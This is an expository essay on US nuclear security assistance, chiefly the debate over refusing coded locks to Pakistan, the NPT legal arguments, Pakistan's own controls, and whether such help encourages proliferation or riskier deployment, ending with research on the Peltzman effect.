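Hecker (2023) points out in *Epilogue* that none of the West's fears about the Russian nuclear complex came true, since there was no serious nuclear accident and nobody stole or sold a weapon. He helped lead the cooperation, so he is judging his own work. American fences, Russian discipline and Russia's economic recovery also helped, and it is impossible to tell how much each contributed. The narrower claims are better supported. Engineers from both countries agree that they built and tested a monitoring system together, and the Russian engineers' reaction in Sarov is good evidence that they learned something they wanted to know.

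Nobody in the roundtable describes a leak of design secrets, though participants would be very reluctant to admit one. The Russian government's behavior is better evidence that no serious leak occurred. Its officials watched the exchange for a decade and became steadily warier of dismantlement and transparency, but the government renewed the exchange after the first five years and supported adding scientific cooperation. It would probably not have done so if the early work had revealed important secrets.

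No agreement now allows the two countries' weapons laboratories to work together on protecting warheads, and as of 2026 there is no public sign that they have resumed doing so. Even a revival limited to safety would begin in a far worse political climate than in 1994, with Russia at war in Ukraine and both countries building new nuclear weapons. In the 1990s the two governments were on better terms than at any time since 1945, and both presidents backed the work. This weakens Vorontsova's conclusion from the exchange that sensitive cooperation is possible "in the absence of political friendship".

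Nokes and White worry more about generational turnover than about politics. They warn that the specialists who built the channel are retiring or dying (an engineer who was 40 at the 1993 Snezhinsk symposium is now 73), and that younger specialists are not meeting their foreign counterparts.

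## Guard equipment without locks for Pakistan

In May 1998, India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons within weeks of each other. Pakistan worried the Americans more, because its army had taken power from elected governments several times, its main enemy was much larger, and militant groups operated on its territory. Pakistani officials asked for help controlling the new weapons, and people in Washington argued for years over how to respond. Following the model of its programme in Russia, the United States eventually sent fences, sensors, helicopters and training, but refused to provide coded locks.

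### After the tests, and after September 2001

*U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (Sanger and Broad, 2007), published in the *New York Times*, reported that Washington was divided in much the same way in 1998 and 2001 over whether to share protective techniques with Pakistan. Atomic scientists wanted to share them, but officials at the State Department and elsewhere held that this would break the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and American law.

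In 1998 the Clinton administration also still hoped to talk Pakistan out of its weapons, and offering a lock would have implied that Pakistan could keep them. Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state, wrote that year that accepting India and Pakistan as nuclear-weapon states would break faith with countries that had given up the chance to build a bomb, and might tempt others to "blast their way into the ranks". *Nuclear Threat Reduction Measures for India and Pakistan*, a 2005 Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, quotes him alongside John Wolf, an assistant secretary of state under George W. Bush. Wolf said in 2002 that pressing the two countries to disarm would not succeed, and that they needed to understand better how to manage the dangers. The Bush administration no longer hoped to disarm Pakistan, so it had one less reason to refuse help.

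Some contact had begun before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Grotto and Hammer's *Nuclear Security Cooperation Between the United States and Pakistan*, a survey of press reports and expert accounts, dates it to 2000, when a "Liaison Committee" of senior scientists from both countries met to help Pakistan create secure codes for commanding its arsenal. In February of that year, Pakistan had set up a National Command Authority, whose military staff, the Strategic Plans Division, ran the arsenal from day to day.

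The September 11 attacks made securing Pakistan's weapons urgent. The United States was about to invade Afghanistan, and some officials feared that the Taliban would then seek those weapons. They also had reason to worry about people inside the Pakistani programme. *PALs for Pals* (McDermott 2009), a student article that argues for sharing the locks, recounts how two Pakistani nuclear scientists founded a charity to support the Taliban and discussed nuclear weapons in a meeting with Osama bin Laden.

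On 2 October 2001 Pakistan's foreign ministry declared the country's nuclear assets "100% secure, under multiple custody". The press reported that Pakistan had moved weapon components to several undisclosed places. This may have hidden them from a raid, but it also put them on the road at a dangerous time. Pervez Musharraf, the general who had seized power in 1999, later wrote that the Americans put him under immense pressure. They feared that an extremist government might replace him and inherit the arsenal, and they doubted that Pakistan could guard it even if he stayed.

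### The refusal

Many nuclear experts in the American government favoured offering the locks, because they ranked Pakistan's arsenal among the world's most vulnerable to terrorists. But the administration decided the law did not allow it. According to Sanger and Broad, some officials also feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons from the locks.

That fear was reasonable for a recent lock, but it makes less sense for a simple switch from the early 1960s. Sanger and Broad mention no proposal to offer Pakistan an older model, and the officials they interviewed seem to have argued about "the technology" without distinguishing older locks from newer ones.

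Lewis (2010), in *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile*, calls the legal restrictions daunting but observes that determined administrations have got around them, as Nixon's did for France. The Bush administration was willing to test legal limits on other national security matters. If it had badly wanted Pakistan to have locks, and Pakistan had badly wanted them, it would probably have asked its lawyers to find a way. The legal argument deserves examination on its merits, but it may not explain the decision by itself.

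### Whether a lock helps a state to "acquire" a bomb

Under Article I of the NPT, the recognised nuclear-weapon states promise "not in any way to assist, encourage or induce" any non-nuclear-weapon state to make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or control over them. Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons, but the treaty still classed it as a non-nuclear-weapon state because it had not exploded a device before 1967. Russia and France had both done so. France's first explosion was in 1960, so this part of Article I did not apply to it, although Sanger and Broad suggest that the NPT was a potential obstacle to the French talks too.

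On the plainest reading, the scientists were right. Pakistan already had nuclear weapons when the Americans debated the locks, so the locks could not have helped it acquire them. A lock does not increase a weapon's power or range. It only prevents unauthorized people from using the weapon.

But Pakistan was also building more warheads. According to the Congressional Research Service, the treaty's negotiators meant "manufacture" to cover the whole process, from beginning to end. An American who advised Pakistani engineers on building a modern lock into a new warhead would be advising them on how to build that warhead, whatever his purpose. He would also find it hard to discuss the lock without discussing the parts around it, and some of that advice might help the weapon work.

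The word "control" could cover locks, since a lock improves a government's control over its weapons. The Congressional Research Service presumes that the matching promise in Article II, by which non-nuclear-weapon states agree not to receive help, covers coded locks. (Pakistan never signed the treaty, so Article II doesn't bind it.) However, the negotiators mainly wanted to prevent allies from gaining the power to decide when to fire American weapons stationed on their soil. A Pakistani lock on a Pakistani bomb, with codes that Pakistan keeps, gives nobody a new power over nuclear weapons.

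American lawyers have interpreted "assist" in the treaty by asking how closely the help is connected to the weapons programme. If the word covered any help at all, even food aid would break the treaty, because it frees money that a government can spend on bombs. A 2001 legal analysis interpreted the connection very broadly and found that aiding Pakistan's weapons programme, even with protective gear alone, would violate international and American law. The administration then sent protective gear, so it must have settled on a narrower interpretation.

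*The Times's Three-Year Silence on Pakistan's Nukes* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2007) describes a working rule that fits what happened. The U.S. government could often share equipment that had uses outside nuclear weapons, such as fences and radiation detectors, but not equipment that only a nuclear weapon could use. Officials can apply this rule easily by looking at the equipment. But it is a poor guide to danger, because it favors helicopters, which Pakistan's army could use in a war against India, over locks, which it could use only to prevent a nuclear explosion.

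George Bunn, who helped draft the treaty as a senior American arms control lawyer, told the magazine that the treaty's text was unclear about this kind of help. He was more certain that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate controls on nuclear exports, would never approve even informal talks about locks, and he thought other American and international rules probably forbade them. The Atomic Energy Act, which had limited the French talks, was a separate obstacle to sharing anything classified.

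Steve Coll, who had covered the debate for the *New Yorker*, said some officials also worried about losing their leverage over Iran. The American case against Iran's nuclear programme rested on the NPT, and it would have been weaker if Washington had seemed careless about its own obligations. This is a better reason for caution than the wording of Article I, because it would apply even if a court had found that sharing the locks was lawful.

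The treaty's text supports the lawyers on some kinds of help but not others. Helping Pakistan build modern locks into new warheads would probably have broken Article I. Explaining what a lock does would not have, since American officials had been doing that in public since 1962. Supplying a simple coded device for an existing weapon falls between the two, and a government could have made a respectable argument that it was legal.

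### The fear of a kill switch

Pakistanis had their own objection to American locks, which they suspected might hide a "kill switch". No one has produced evidence that the Americans planned such a device, but Pakistan's army had reason to distrust them. The United States had been trying to stop Pakistan's nuclear programme for nearly thirty years. It overlooked the programme's progress while it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, then cut off aid in 1990, shortly after that army left.

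A donated lock is also especially hard for a suspicious government to inspect. To make sure that it only checked a code, Pakistani engineers would have had to open it and understand every part, which the makers of good modern locks try to prevent. The Americans could have answered the suspicion by handing over full drawings, but that would have taught Pakistan what some Americans were afraid to teach it. Russia's military had avoided the problem in the 1990s by choosing a monitoring system that Russian firms had built and that went on the outside of a container.

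Pakistani engineers could also have followed the French method, designing their own lock and describing it to Americans, who would have told them what was wrong with it. This would have addressed the worry about a kill switch, but Pakistan would have had to describe its warheads. Lewis suspects that reluctance to disclose secrets may have mattered as much to Pakistani officials as the fear of sabotage.

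Feroz Khan, a retired brigadier who served in the Strategic Plans Division, supports Lewis. He says the Americans wanted information about the design of Pakistan's weapons, while Pakistan wanted only the concept of the locks. Khan was loyal to his old service and would naturally blame the Americans for the difficulty. Still, his account is easy to believe. American engineers could not give useful advice on fitting a lock without knowing about the weapon it was for, and a Pakistani officer would have found their questions hard to tell apart from espionage.

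It is less obvious what Pakistan could have gained from the concept. The Congressional Research Service thought India and Pakistan had probably exhausted the public sources on locks by 2005. Pakistani engineers may have wanted details that published descriptions leave out, such as how commanders store and distribute codes, or how designers balance the risk that a lock fails to open.

Pakistan was not the only country reluctant to accept American locks. Even Britain, whose nuclear forces had worked with America's for decades, reportedly showed no interest when the Americans proposed sharing them. When an interviewer asked Musharraf in 2008 about more American help, he said, "Nobody should tell us what to do." But Pakistan also feared being disarmed. In 2009 the *New Yorker* reported that an American squad was ready to enter the country and secure weapon components after a coup. Finlay and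 Rojansky say the story caused a controversy there, and they argued that any new aid programme would have to come with clear assurances that it was not a first step towards disarming Pakistan.

### Locks or separate storage

Harold Agnew was the most outspoken advocate of sharing. He had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and, long before that, had joined the tour of NATO bases that led to the first coded locks. Told that lawyers considered the technology classified, he called this nonsense. "Anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this," he told Sanger and Broad, naming India, Pakistan, China and Iran as examples. He mainly wanted to ensure that the people handling the weapons could not use them without proper authorisation.

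Agnew's argument is strong where a country already has nuclear weapons and its soldiers will handle them fully assembled. Withholding locks will not disarm the country, and an unauthorised launch would do the same harm whether or not the country had a right to its arsenal. The argument is weaker for Iran, which had signed the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state and had no weapons in 2007. A standing promise to help any country that acquired nuclear weapons would have given Iran reason to expect help from American engineers, as well as American sanctions, after a test.

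Lee Feinstein, a former State Department official, instead warned the administration against letting its new friendships with India and Pakistan push non-proliferation aside, because both countries still had key decisions to make about their nuclear programmes, including whether to deploy weapons ready for use. He and others wanted both arsenals to stay de-mated. His essay appeared in a collection from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, written as the United States grew close to both countries at the same time (Feinstein, Clad and colleagues, 2002). In the same collection, Lewis Dunn, a non-proliferation specialist, examined the conflict between improving nuclear security and obeying the legal bans on nuclear assistance.

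Official US policy supported separate storage. After the 1998 tests Washington asked India and Pakistan not to deploy nuclear weapons, and a 2002 act of Congress listed a commitment not to deploy them among its aims for the region. The same law called for "modern, effective systems" to protect weapons against theft, accident and unauthorised use. A country can meet both demands by relying on guards, vaults and screened staff. Locks are harder to reconcile with non-deployment because they remove one of the reasons for keeping weapons apart, and that added danger has to be weighed against the protection they provide.

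Agnew and Feinstein disagreed mainly about what Pakistan would do without locks, much as officials in the early 1960s had disagreed about the Soviet Union. Feinstein's policy required no transfer of technology, and it was better if Pakistan's generals would leave the weapons in storage even when they expected an Indian attack. In 2001 the Pentagon described Pakistan's weapons as stored in "component form", which supported Feinstein's position for peacetime. General Khalid Kidwai, who headed the Strategic Plans Division, was less reassuring about a crisis. He told a journalist that "the weapons will be ready to go in no time", whether yards or miles separated the parts.

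### What the money bought

American help, which did not include the locks, came to almost $100 million between 2001 and 2007. Officials at the Energy and State departments designed the programme, drawing heavily on their experience in the former Soviet Union, and hid the money in secret parts of the budget. The sum was slightly less than one per cent of the roughly $10 billion in known American aid to Pakistan over the period, and much less than the United States was spending in Russia, though Pakistan had far fewer weapons to guard.

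Sanger and Broad, Grotto and Hammer and Lewis describe the main items:

| Help | Purpose | What Americans knew of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Fencing, intrusion detectors, surveillance and identity checks | To keep intruders out of sites and track who entered | The Strategic Plans Division received the equipment and decided where it went |
| Helicopters and night-vision goggles | To help guards respond to an attack | Pakistan also received such items openly as military aid, so the total for guarding weapons is uncertain |
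| Equipment to detect and track nuclear material | To find material that left a secure area | Pakistan said it was for ports and other exit points |
| Courses at Sandia, the American weapons laboratory | To train about 200 Pakistanis, who then trained others at home | No direct access to the staff at the sites |
| A training centre in Pakistan | To train staff locally | Due to open in 2007; still not operating in late 2010 |
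| A model for screening staff | To find people who might steal or misuse weapons | Pakistan adopted a screening programme and ran it itself |

According to Lewis, Pakistan's version of the screening seemed to pay less attention to drinking, and more to personal finances and religious attitudes, than the version the Americans had supported in Russia.

Pakistan set three conditions, according to Mark Fitzpatrick, a former State Department official whom Lewis cites. It would not accept any intrusion it considered unwarranted, it would choose the technologies, and the Strategic Plans Division would receive everything. Americans therefore never visited the weapon sites. The Pakistanis did not want to reveal where their weapons were, or how much new bomb-grade material they were making and what kind.

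In Russia, the Pentagon had refused to pay for installing fences that its staff could not see. In Pakistan, the Americans accepted from the start that they would not see the equipment in place. They had less leverage because they needed Pakistan for the war in Afghanistan, and Pakistan risked more by letting them in. Russia had thousands of warheads, so it had no reason to fear that an American visitor would help someone destroy them all. Pakistan had perhaps a hundred, and its officers expected India, or even the United States, to try to seize or bomb them in a crisis.

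A former official in the programme told Sanger and Broad, "You are never sure what you really accomplished," and said everything had taken far longer than it should. Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was more confident, saying in November 2007 that he saw no sign that the weapons were in jeopardy. A senior official said Mullen's remarks drew on two new intelligence assessments. Both judged the arsenal safe under current conditions, but the United States had started the programme because it feared that conditions would change. John McLaughlin, a former deputy director of the CIA, was confident that the Pakistanis were very serious about security, and also that someone in Pakistan was very intent on getting hold of the material.

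Three years later Lewis concluded that the assistance had been successful "by most anecdotal measures", which is a fair summary of the evidence. Pakistan's peacetime security very probably improved after 2001, and the American training seems to have influenced how it screens staff. But Pakistan also reorganised its nuclear forces for its own reasons, and outsiders cannot separate the effect of that reorganisation from the effect of American assistance.

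The programme would not have prevented the worst failure in Pakistan's record even if it had started earlier. A. Q. Khan, the metallurgist who led the country's uranium enrichment work, sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea over two decades. Fences would not have stopped him because he already had access, and coded locks on warheads would not have stopped him selling centrifuges. The new screening might have caught a junior employee doing the same. But Pakistan's rules, as the Congressional Research Service described them in 2005, left top-level people, including scientists, to the control of their own organisations without psychological screening, and Khan had run his own laboratory.

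### The newspaper's delay and the conflicting reports

The *New York Times* learned of the programme in 2004 and agreed not to publish at the request of the Bush administration, which argued that disclosure could hurt the effort to secure the weapons. The White House withdrew its objection in November 2007, when the paper returned to the subject as Musharraf's hold on power weakened. A spokesman said that details had come out over time and "there was no point in still maintaining our objection", according to *NY Times Says It Held Back Story on Pakistan-US Nuclear Security Program*, published by RCFP, an American press-freedom organisation.

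NBC had already reported in February 2004 that the United States was spending millions to protect Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and Coll had described the equipment on offer and the argument over locks in February 2006. The request for secrecy was plausible at first, since Musharraf faced violent opposition at home to his alliance with the United States, but it became harder to justify after NBC's report. CJR's criticism that the paper deprived its readers of a debate about law and policy is sound for the later part of the delay.

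When the story appeared, Pakistan's foreign office called it distorted and exaggerated. Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007) reproduces the statement at length. The spokesman said the cooperation consisted essentially of "rudimentary training" and ideas for improving surveillance, and that Pakistan had always been clear about its "red lines". Pakistanis could still read about the rest, because Dawn, one of the country's main English-language newspapers, had summarised the American report, including the refusal of the locks and the suspected kill switch. Both governments had reasons to slant their accounts, since Pakistan wanted the help to look trivial and American officials wanted to show that they had acted on a well-known danger.

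The reports also conflict on whether Pakistan received help with locks. NBC had said in 2004 that American money was helping Pakistan develop "secret authorization codes". In November 2007, NBC producer Robert Windrem wrote on the MSNBC website that the United States had secretly provided technology and training in 2003 so that Pakistani scientists could develop permissive action links. He told CJR that American and Pakistani sources had described "table top" discussions of how the locks worked, and that a former very senior CIA official had confirmed the assistance. Later that month, Sanger and Broad reported that the administration had decided it could not share the system. Lewis took this at the time as definitive evidence that Pakistan had not received such help.

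The accounts conflict less than they first seem to. Sanger and Broad also quote officials as saying that the United States had in the past shared ideas, but not technologies, for such safeguards. American experts could have explained the logic of a coded lock without supplying one, and Feroz Khan's claim that Pakistan wanted only the concept suggests that it would have welcomed such a conversation. The Liaison Committee of 2000 had already met to discuss command codes. Windrem's word "technology" is the hardest part to accept, because Pakistan denies receiving any American locks and no one has described a device that it received. Windrem thought the distinction between ideas and technology unimportant, since a country that can build a nuclear weapon can easily manufacture a lock.

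It is unclear whether the programme continued after 2007. Officials discussed a second phase with more equipment, but some observers believe the work ended that year. Reports in 2009 described secret talks about expanding cooperation and shipping some of Pakistan's highly enriched uranium to the United States. Pakistan denied this, and its newspapers published angry editorials. Leaked American cables later confirmed that the two governments had disagreed over that uranium and over the security of the arsenal (National Security Archive, 2010).

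### Pakistan's own controls

Pakistani officials say Pakistan built its own locks. From the early 2000s they described their system as the "functional equivalent" of permissive action links, and Sanger nicknamed it "PakPALs". Samar Mubarakmand, a leading Pakistani weapons scientist, said engineers install the devices during manufacture. Commanders issue the codes shortly before use.

Lewis doubts that these are permissive action links in the modern American sense. He infers from the public descriptions that a pilot or missile crew enters the code from the cockpit or launcher, and that the device lacks the tamper resistance of recent American locks. If he is right, Pakistan has something closer to the American locks of the 1960s, which would stop a crew from firing without orders but offer less protection against a thief with time and skill. Lewis relied on a few remarks by officials who had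 good reason to be vague, so the devices could be stronger or weaker than he infers.

Pakistan's other controls are better documented. In 2010 it kept the nuclear cores apart from the rest of its weapons, at perhaps half a dozen sites, with a security force of about 10,000 under the Strategic Plans Division. The division and three intelligence agencies screened key staff every two years. In 2005 the Congressional Research Service found no information on whether Pakistan required two people to be present with a weapon. Musharraf said his arrangements were "already the best in the world", but that did not show whether they included such a rule.

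Military staff ran the daily operations and budget of the National Command Authority, although Grotto and Hammer describe it as a civilian agency chaired by the president and prime minister. In November 2009 the president passed the chair to the prime minister. The military's role may not have mattered much for preventing a rogue launch, since the army was the one institution in Pakistan with the discipline to enforce the rules. But the arrangement did not settle what would happen if the army itself divided.

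All these arrangements were for peacetime. Lewis warned that once Pakistan assembled its weapons and sent them out on mobile launchers, it would suspend many of its normal procedures and might give commanders the codes in case they lost contact with headquarters. He thought American aid could make this worse, because Pakistani officers might move the weapons out early in a crisis if they believed the Americans had learned where they were kept. He therefore advised Washington to respect Pakistan's limits, plan an end to the aid and try to calm relations with India. He saw no need to give Pakistan detailed designs for locks, but suggested that the United States might declassify more about safety and security features, or pass such information through China or France.

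New Age Islam's *Nuclear-armed Jihadis* (2009), a repost of an article by Sanger, reports that American officials feared a militant group would provoke a confrontation with India so that Pakistan would move short-range nuclear weapons towards the front, where the group could seize them. When gunmen attacked Mumbai in November 2008, some officials wondered whether that was one of the motives.

Pakistan made the problem harder with the Nasr, a missile it first tested in April 2011 and intended for use against Indian troops who crossed the border. Its range is only about 60 kilometres, so it has to be near the fighting to be useful. Indian troops may overrun the launcher if its warhead has to be brought from a distant store, but a warhead that travels with the launcher loses the protection of separate storage. Pakistani officials insist that the central command would still decide whether to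 fire. A good lock would help ensure this, provided that the field commander did not already have the code.

In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days with missiles, drones and aircraft. India struck several Pakistani air bases, including one in Rawalpindi, where Pakistan's army has its headquarters. On 10 May Pakistani officials said that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, but the defence minister then denied that there was one. A ceasefire followed the same day. Nothing made public since shows that Pakistan took warheads out of storage, which is some evidence that its controls, and its restraint, held under attack. The fighting ended before any Indian ground advance, which could have tested them more severely.

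Pant and Mishra (2025), writing from an Indian point of view, complain that Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, visited the United States twice in two months soon afterwards and made nuclear threats against India while there. They say the Trump administration was moving quickly to embrace Pakistan. The warmer relationship might have reopened discussion of nuclear security, but neither government has announced any new help with the weapons.

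In November 2025 Pakistan amended its constitution. Munir became chief of defence forces as well as head of the army, and the amendment created a commander of a National Strategic Command, whom the prime minister appoints from the army on Munir's recommendation. This puts the nuclear forces more firmly under one officer, which should make an unauthorised launch by a subordinate less likely but also makes control depend more on that officer's judgement. Little else about Pakistan's controls had become public by late 2026, and outsiders still do not know whether a short-range missile unit would leave its base with its warheads, or who in the unit would hold the codes.

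## Whether help encourages more weapons or riskier deployment

Some opponents of giving Pakistan coded locks worried that other governments might conclude that building a bomb earns American help, and that Pakistan might feel able to keep its own weapons readier to fire. Specialists call the spread of nuclear weapons to more states horizontal proliferation, and the growth or readier deployment of an existing arsenal vertical proliferation. The two objections need different evidence, since the first depends on what governments without the bomb notice, and the second on what the recipient would have done without help.

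### Help as a reward for building the bomb

Four American writers saw a danger that helping new nuclear states with safety or control would look like forgiveness. Lewis Dunn discussed living with such states in his 1982 book *Controlling the Bomb*. The other three wrote a decade later, after the Soviet collapse had left nuclear weapons in four countries. Feaver's *Command and Control in Emerging Nuclear Nations* (1992) covered how new nuclear states would control their weapons, and Giles's *Safeguarding the Undeclared Nuclear Arsenals* (1993) covered states that had not admitted to having any. Steven Miller discussed aid to such states in the 1993 book *New Nuclear Nations*.

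A government considering a bomb weighs the security and prestige it hopes to gain against the expense, sanctions and isolation it expects. If it sees the United States punish a new nuclear state for a few years and then send engineers, it will expect a smaller penalty. The help also has practical value, because the newcomer does not have to work out every safety measure on its own. Countries that gave up the chance to build a bomb may feel cheated, which was the basis of Talbott's warning in 1998.

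The signal would have been plainest for the arsenals Giles studied, those of India, Israel and Pakistan, because sending locks would have meant acknowledging weapons that their owners denied having. Collins, Durham-Ruiz and colleagues (1995), American officers at the Air Command and Staff College, argued in *Safety, Security, and Stability* that this secrecy was a reason to change the policy. They thought fear of sanctions had driven these states to hide their arsenals, which made it almost impossible to negotiate them away. An offer of help might bring the weapons into the open and begin a conversation about giving them up. India and Pakistan openly tested their weapons three years later, but no such negotiation got anywhere, so secrecy was evidently not the main reason the weapons remained.

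The same officers cited American help to Britain as a precedent. It is a poor one for their purpose because the United States helped Britain build better weapons, and supporters of the NPT fear that help with safety will also lead to better weapons.

Frketic, Harrison and colleagues (1996), four officers on fellowships at Harvard, pointed out in *Proliferation Management in the Third Nuclear Age* that a nuclear programme takes a huge investment, which governments usually make because they feel threatened. They commit themselves long before anyone in Washington thinks of helping, so the prospect of help is unlikely to be their reason for building weapons. Pakistan, for example, decided to build a bomb in 1972, weeks after losing a war with India. No Pakistani leader at the time could have expected the United States to pay for security fences thirty years later.

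This reply holds for the state that gets the help, but not for the next one, which can see how the first was treated. Frketic and colleagues partly recognized this problem. They accepted that status is one reason states want nuclear weapons, and said that help must not raise the recipient's standing. They also noted that each gift sets a precedent, so a state later refused the same money may see the refusal as hostile.

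Martel and Pendley's *Nuclear Coexistence* (1994), an Air War College study, went much further. It proposed that the United States help new nuclear states keep their arsenals safe if those arsenals stabilised their region, and stop other new arsenals, by force if necessary. As official policy, this would have sent the message that the objectors feared, because a government that wanted a bomb could have worked out how to qualify for help.

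Martel and Pendley also thought that dissuasion was failing, and cited Ukraine's refusal to give up its Soviet weapons as evidence. Ukraine agreed that same year to send the warheads to Russia, and the last of them left in 1996. Ukraine was an unusual case because Moscow still controlled the launch codes for the long-range missiles. But if Washington had accepted a Ukrainian arsenal in 1993 and worked to make it safe, one of the major successes of non-proliferation policy would probably not have happened.

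### Whether help has ever swayed a government

No one has identified a state that decided to build or keep nuclear weapons because the United States had helped another state protect its own. A rival's nuclear weapons are a far stronger reason to build them than the prospect of free help protecting them, yet few rivals of new nuclear states have done so, according to *The Cost of Restraint*. The article, published in *International Security*, compares India's responses to the Chinese and Pakistani bombs.

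The record is a weaker test of the objection than it looks, however, because other governments did not know about much of the help. The French talks stayed secret until 1989. The press first reported the Pakistani programme in 2004, and the *New York Times* gave a full account only in 2007. The help to Russia was public, but Russia was a recognised nuclear power under the NPT, so it showed aspiring nuclear states little about how Washington would treat a newcomer. The United States has never openly given locks to a country that built its bomb in defiance of the treaty, so the effect of doing so is a matter of judgement.

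One reason to expect a small effect is that fences and a course at Sandia would add little to the much larger signals governments have already seen. In September 2001, less than two weeks after the attacks on New York and Washington, President Bush lifted the sanctions that followed the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests. Between 2005 and 2008 he negotiated an exception to international rules that let India buy reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons. Leaders could take these decisions as proof that Washington forgives countries that build nuclear weapons. They could also find a reason to keep a bomb in what happened to Libya, which gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 and whose ruler fell to a NATO-backed uprising in 2011. North Korean officials have drawn that lesson publicly.

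Helping an enemy also need not imply approval. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding 2024) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety and security even during the Cold War. Nobody took this as American approval of the Soviet arsenal. The horizontal objection is therefore weak against limited help to a state that already has weapons and will clearly keep them. It is much stronger against a standing promise like Agnew's, which a government could count on before it had built a weapon.

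### Condemn, strike or assist

Feaver returned to the subject with the political scientist Emerson Niou. Feaver and Niou (1996), in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, modelled the United States facing a single state that is acquiring nuclear weapons. The United States can condemn the state and keep denying it materials in the hope that it gives up, attack it, or accept that it has the bomb and help make the weapons safe. They began from a drawback of condemnation, which is that a state cut off from outside supplies is more likely to end up with an unsafe arsenal.

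The best choice depends on whether the Americans are "purists" or "pragmatists" about proliferation, on the other state's size, friendliness to the United States and tolerance of risk, and on how far its weapons program has advanced. Feaver and Niou distinguish four phases: before the state has a weapon, after it has one but before deployment, during deployment, and after full deployment.

This simplified version of the argument uses notation that is not in the original. Let B be the harm the United States expects from the other state having the bomb at all, and A the harm it expects from accidents and unauthorised use. Let r be the chance that condemnation persuades the state to disarm, s the share of A that help would remove, N the damage that helping does to non-proliferation efforts elsewhere, and W the harm from a successful attack.

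| American choice | Expected cost to the United States |
|---|---|
| Condemn | (1 − r)(B + A) |
| Strike | W |
| Assist | B + (1 − s)A + N |

Helping is better than condemning when sA is greater than r(B + A) + N. The accidents and unauthorised launches that help would prevent have to outweigh the lost chance of disarmament plus the damage to the wider effort. Suppose B is 50, A is 20, N is 4, and help would halve the danger from accidents and unauthorised use. The prevented harm is then 10, and Washington should go on condemning if it sees more than about a 9 per cent chance that the other state will disarm. These numbers are invented, but they show that a modest error in estimating r can reverse the decision, which is why the dispute over Ukraine mattered so much.

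A purist assigns high values to B and N, and will condemn or strike where a pragmatist would help. The phases matter because r falls as a state spends more on its weapons and grows used to having them, while W rises once the state can retaliate. A also rises as the weapons pass from a few scientists to ordinary troops. Persuasion or force therefore makes most sense in the early phases, and help in the later ones.

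In the model, an attack on a small rival is a serious possibility until it can retaliate. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003, wrongly believing that Iraq was rebuilding its weapons programmes, and in June 2025 it bombed enrichment plants in Iran, which had no bomb. It has not attacked North Korea since the North's first nuclear test in 2006. This pattern fits the model, but governments' reluctance to attack nuclear states is easy to explain without one.

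Attacking a friend is out of the question and B is small, so help becomes attractive once the friend has clearly decided to keep its weapons. Before then, persuasion may work unusually well because friends often depend on American protection. The United States used that dependence to press South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their nuclear ambitions. France had clearly decided to keep its weapons by 1971, and Nixon's policy towards it looks much like what the model would predict for a pragmatist.

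For a great power, no attack is worth the consequences and condemnation has almost no chance of success, so help is the only choice that achieves anything unless N is very large. The model therefore predicted that the United States would help China, but China did not get American locks. The model leaves out what each government would learn about the other's warheads while fitting a lock, which may well explain the wrong prediction.

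Feaver and Niou treated a small enemy such as North Korea as a signalling game, in which each side has to infer the other's real preferences from its behaviour. North Korea wants never to be attacked, whether American leaders are purists or pragmatists, and the United States wants North Korea never to deploy its weapons, whatever sort of state it is. The game gives a further reason not to offer help early. A purist would not make the offer, so a government that receives one can conclude that it is dealing with pragmatists and deploy without much fear of attack. North Korea did deploy its weapons and was not attacked, and American engineers never helped it with safety or control.

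### Seat belts and racing cars

Frketic and colleagues called the trading of safety for readiness the most widely recognised drawback of helping. A government that trusts its safeguards may take more risks elsewhere, as American officials feared the Soviet Union would in the early 1960s.

Economists call this pattern the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman of the University of Chicago. In 1975 he published a study of the safety equipment, such as seat belts, that the American government had required in cars since the 1960s. He argued that by making crashes less deadly, the rules led people to drive more "intensely", as *Essential UCLA School of Economics* (Essential Scholars, 2023) puts it. Pedestrians would bear the added risk without any protection from the seat belts. Peltzman concluded from trends in road deaths that extra deaths among people outside cars had cancelled out the lives saved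 inside them. *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (American Enterprise Institute), the longer version of his study, makes the weaker claim that the evidence is "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

Other researchers disputed the size of the effect. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, contrasted Peltzman's conclusion with studies in which seat belts and safer car designs had substantially reduced occupant deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found that drivers took some extra risks, but the engineering gains appeared to far outweigh them. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no sign of the effect.

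Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) reviewed this literature in *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*. They noted that most studies had found some offsetting but had relied on national or state totals, which cannot separate drivers who had the new equipment from those who did not. Their own data on individual drivers supported Peltzman's view. Airbags and anti-lock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, apparently because drivers used the extra safety to travel faster.

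Racing drivers have also used some of their added safety to drive faster. A 2010 study of NASCAR, the American stock-car series, found that compulsory head and neck restraints almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, but the number of accidents per race rose. In Formula One, safer cars led to more reckless driving, and the changes introduced between 1963 and 1973 had little or no net effect on the number of driver casualties, according to *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*.

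Peltzman now calls his study "a primitive piece of work" and tells people to wear their seat belts. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he says his critics accept that people respond to safety by taking more risk, and that the argument is about how much. The research supports this. Ordinary drivers usually seem to offset part of the safety gain by taking more risk, and in some studies they occasionally offset all of it.

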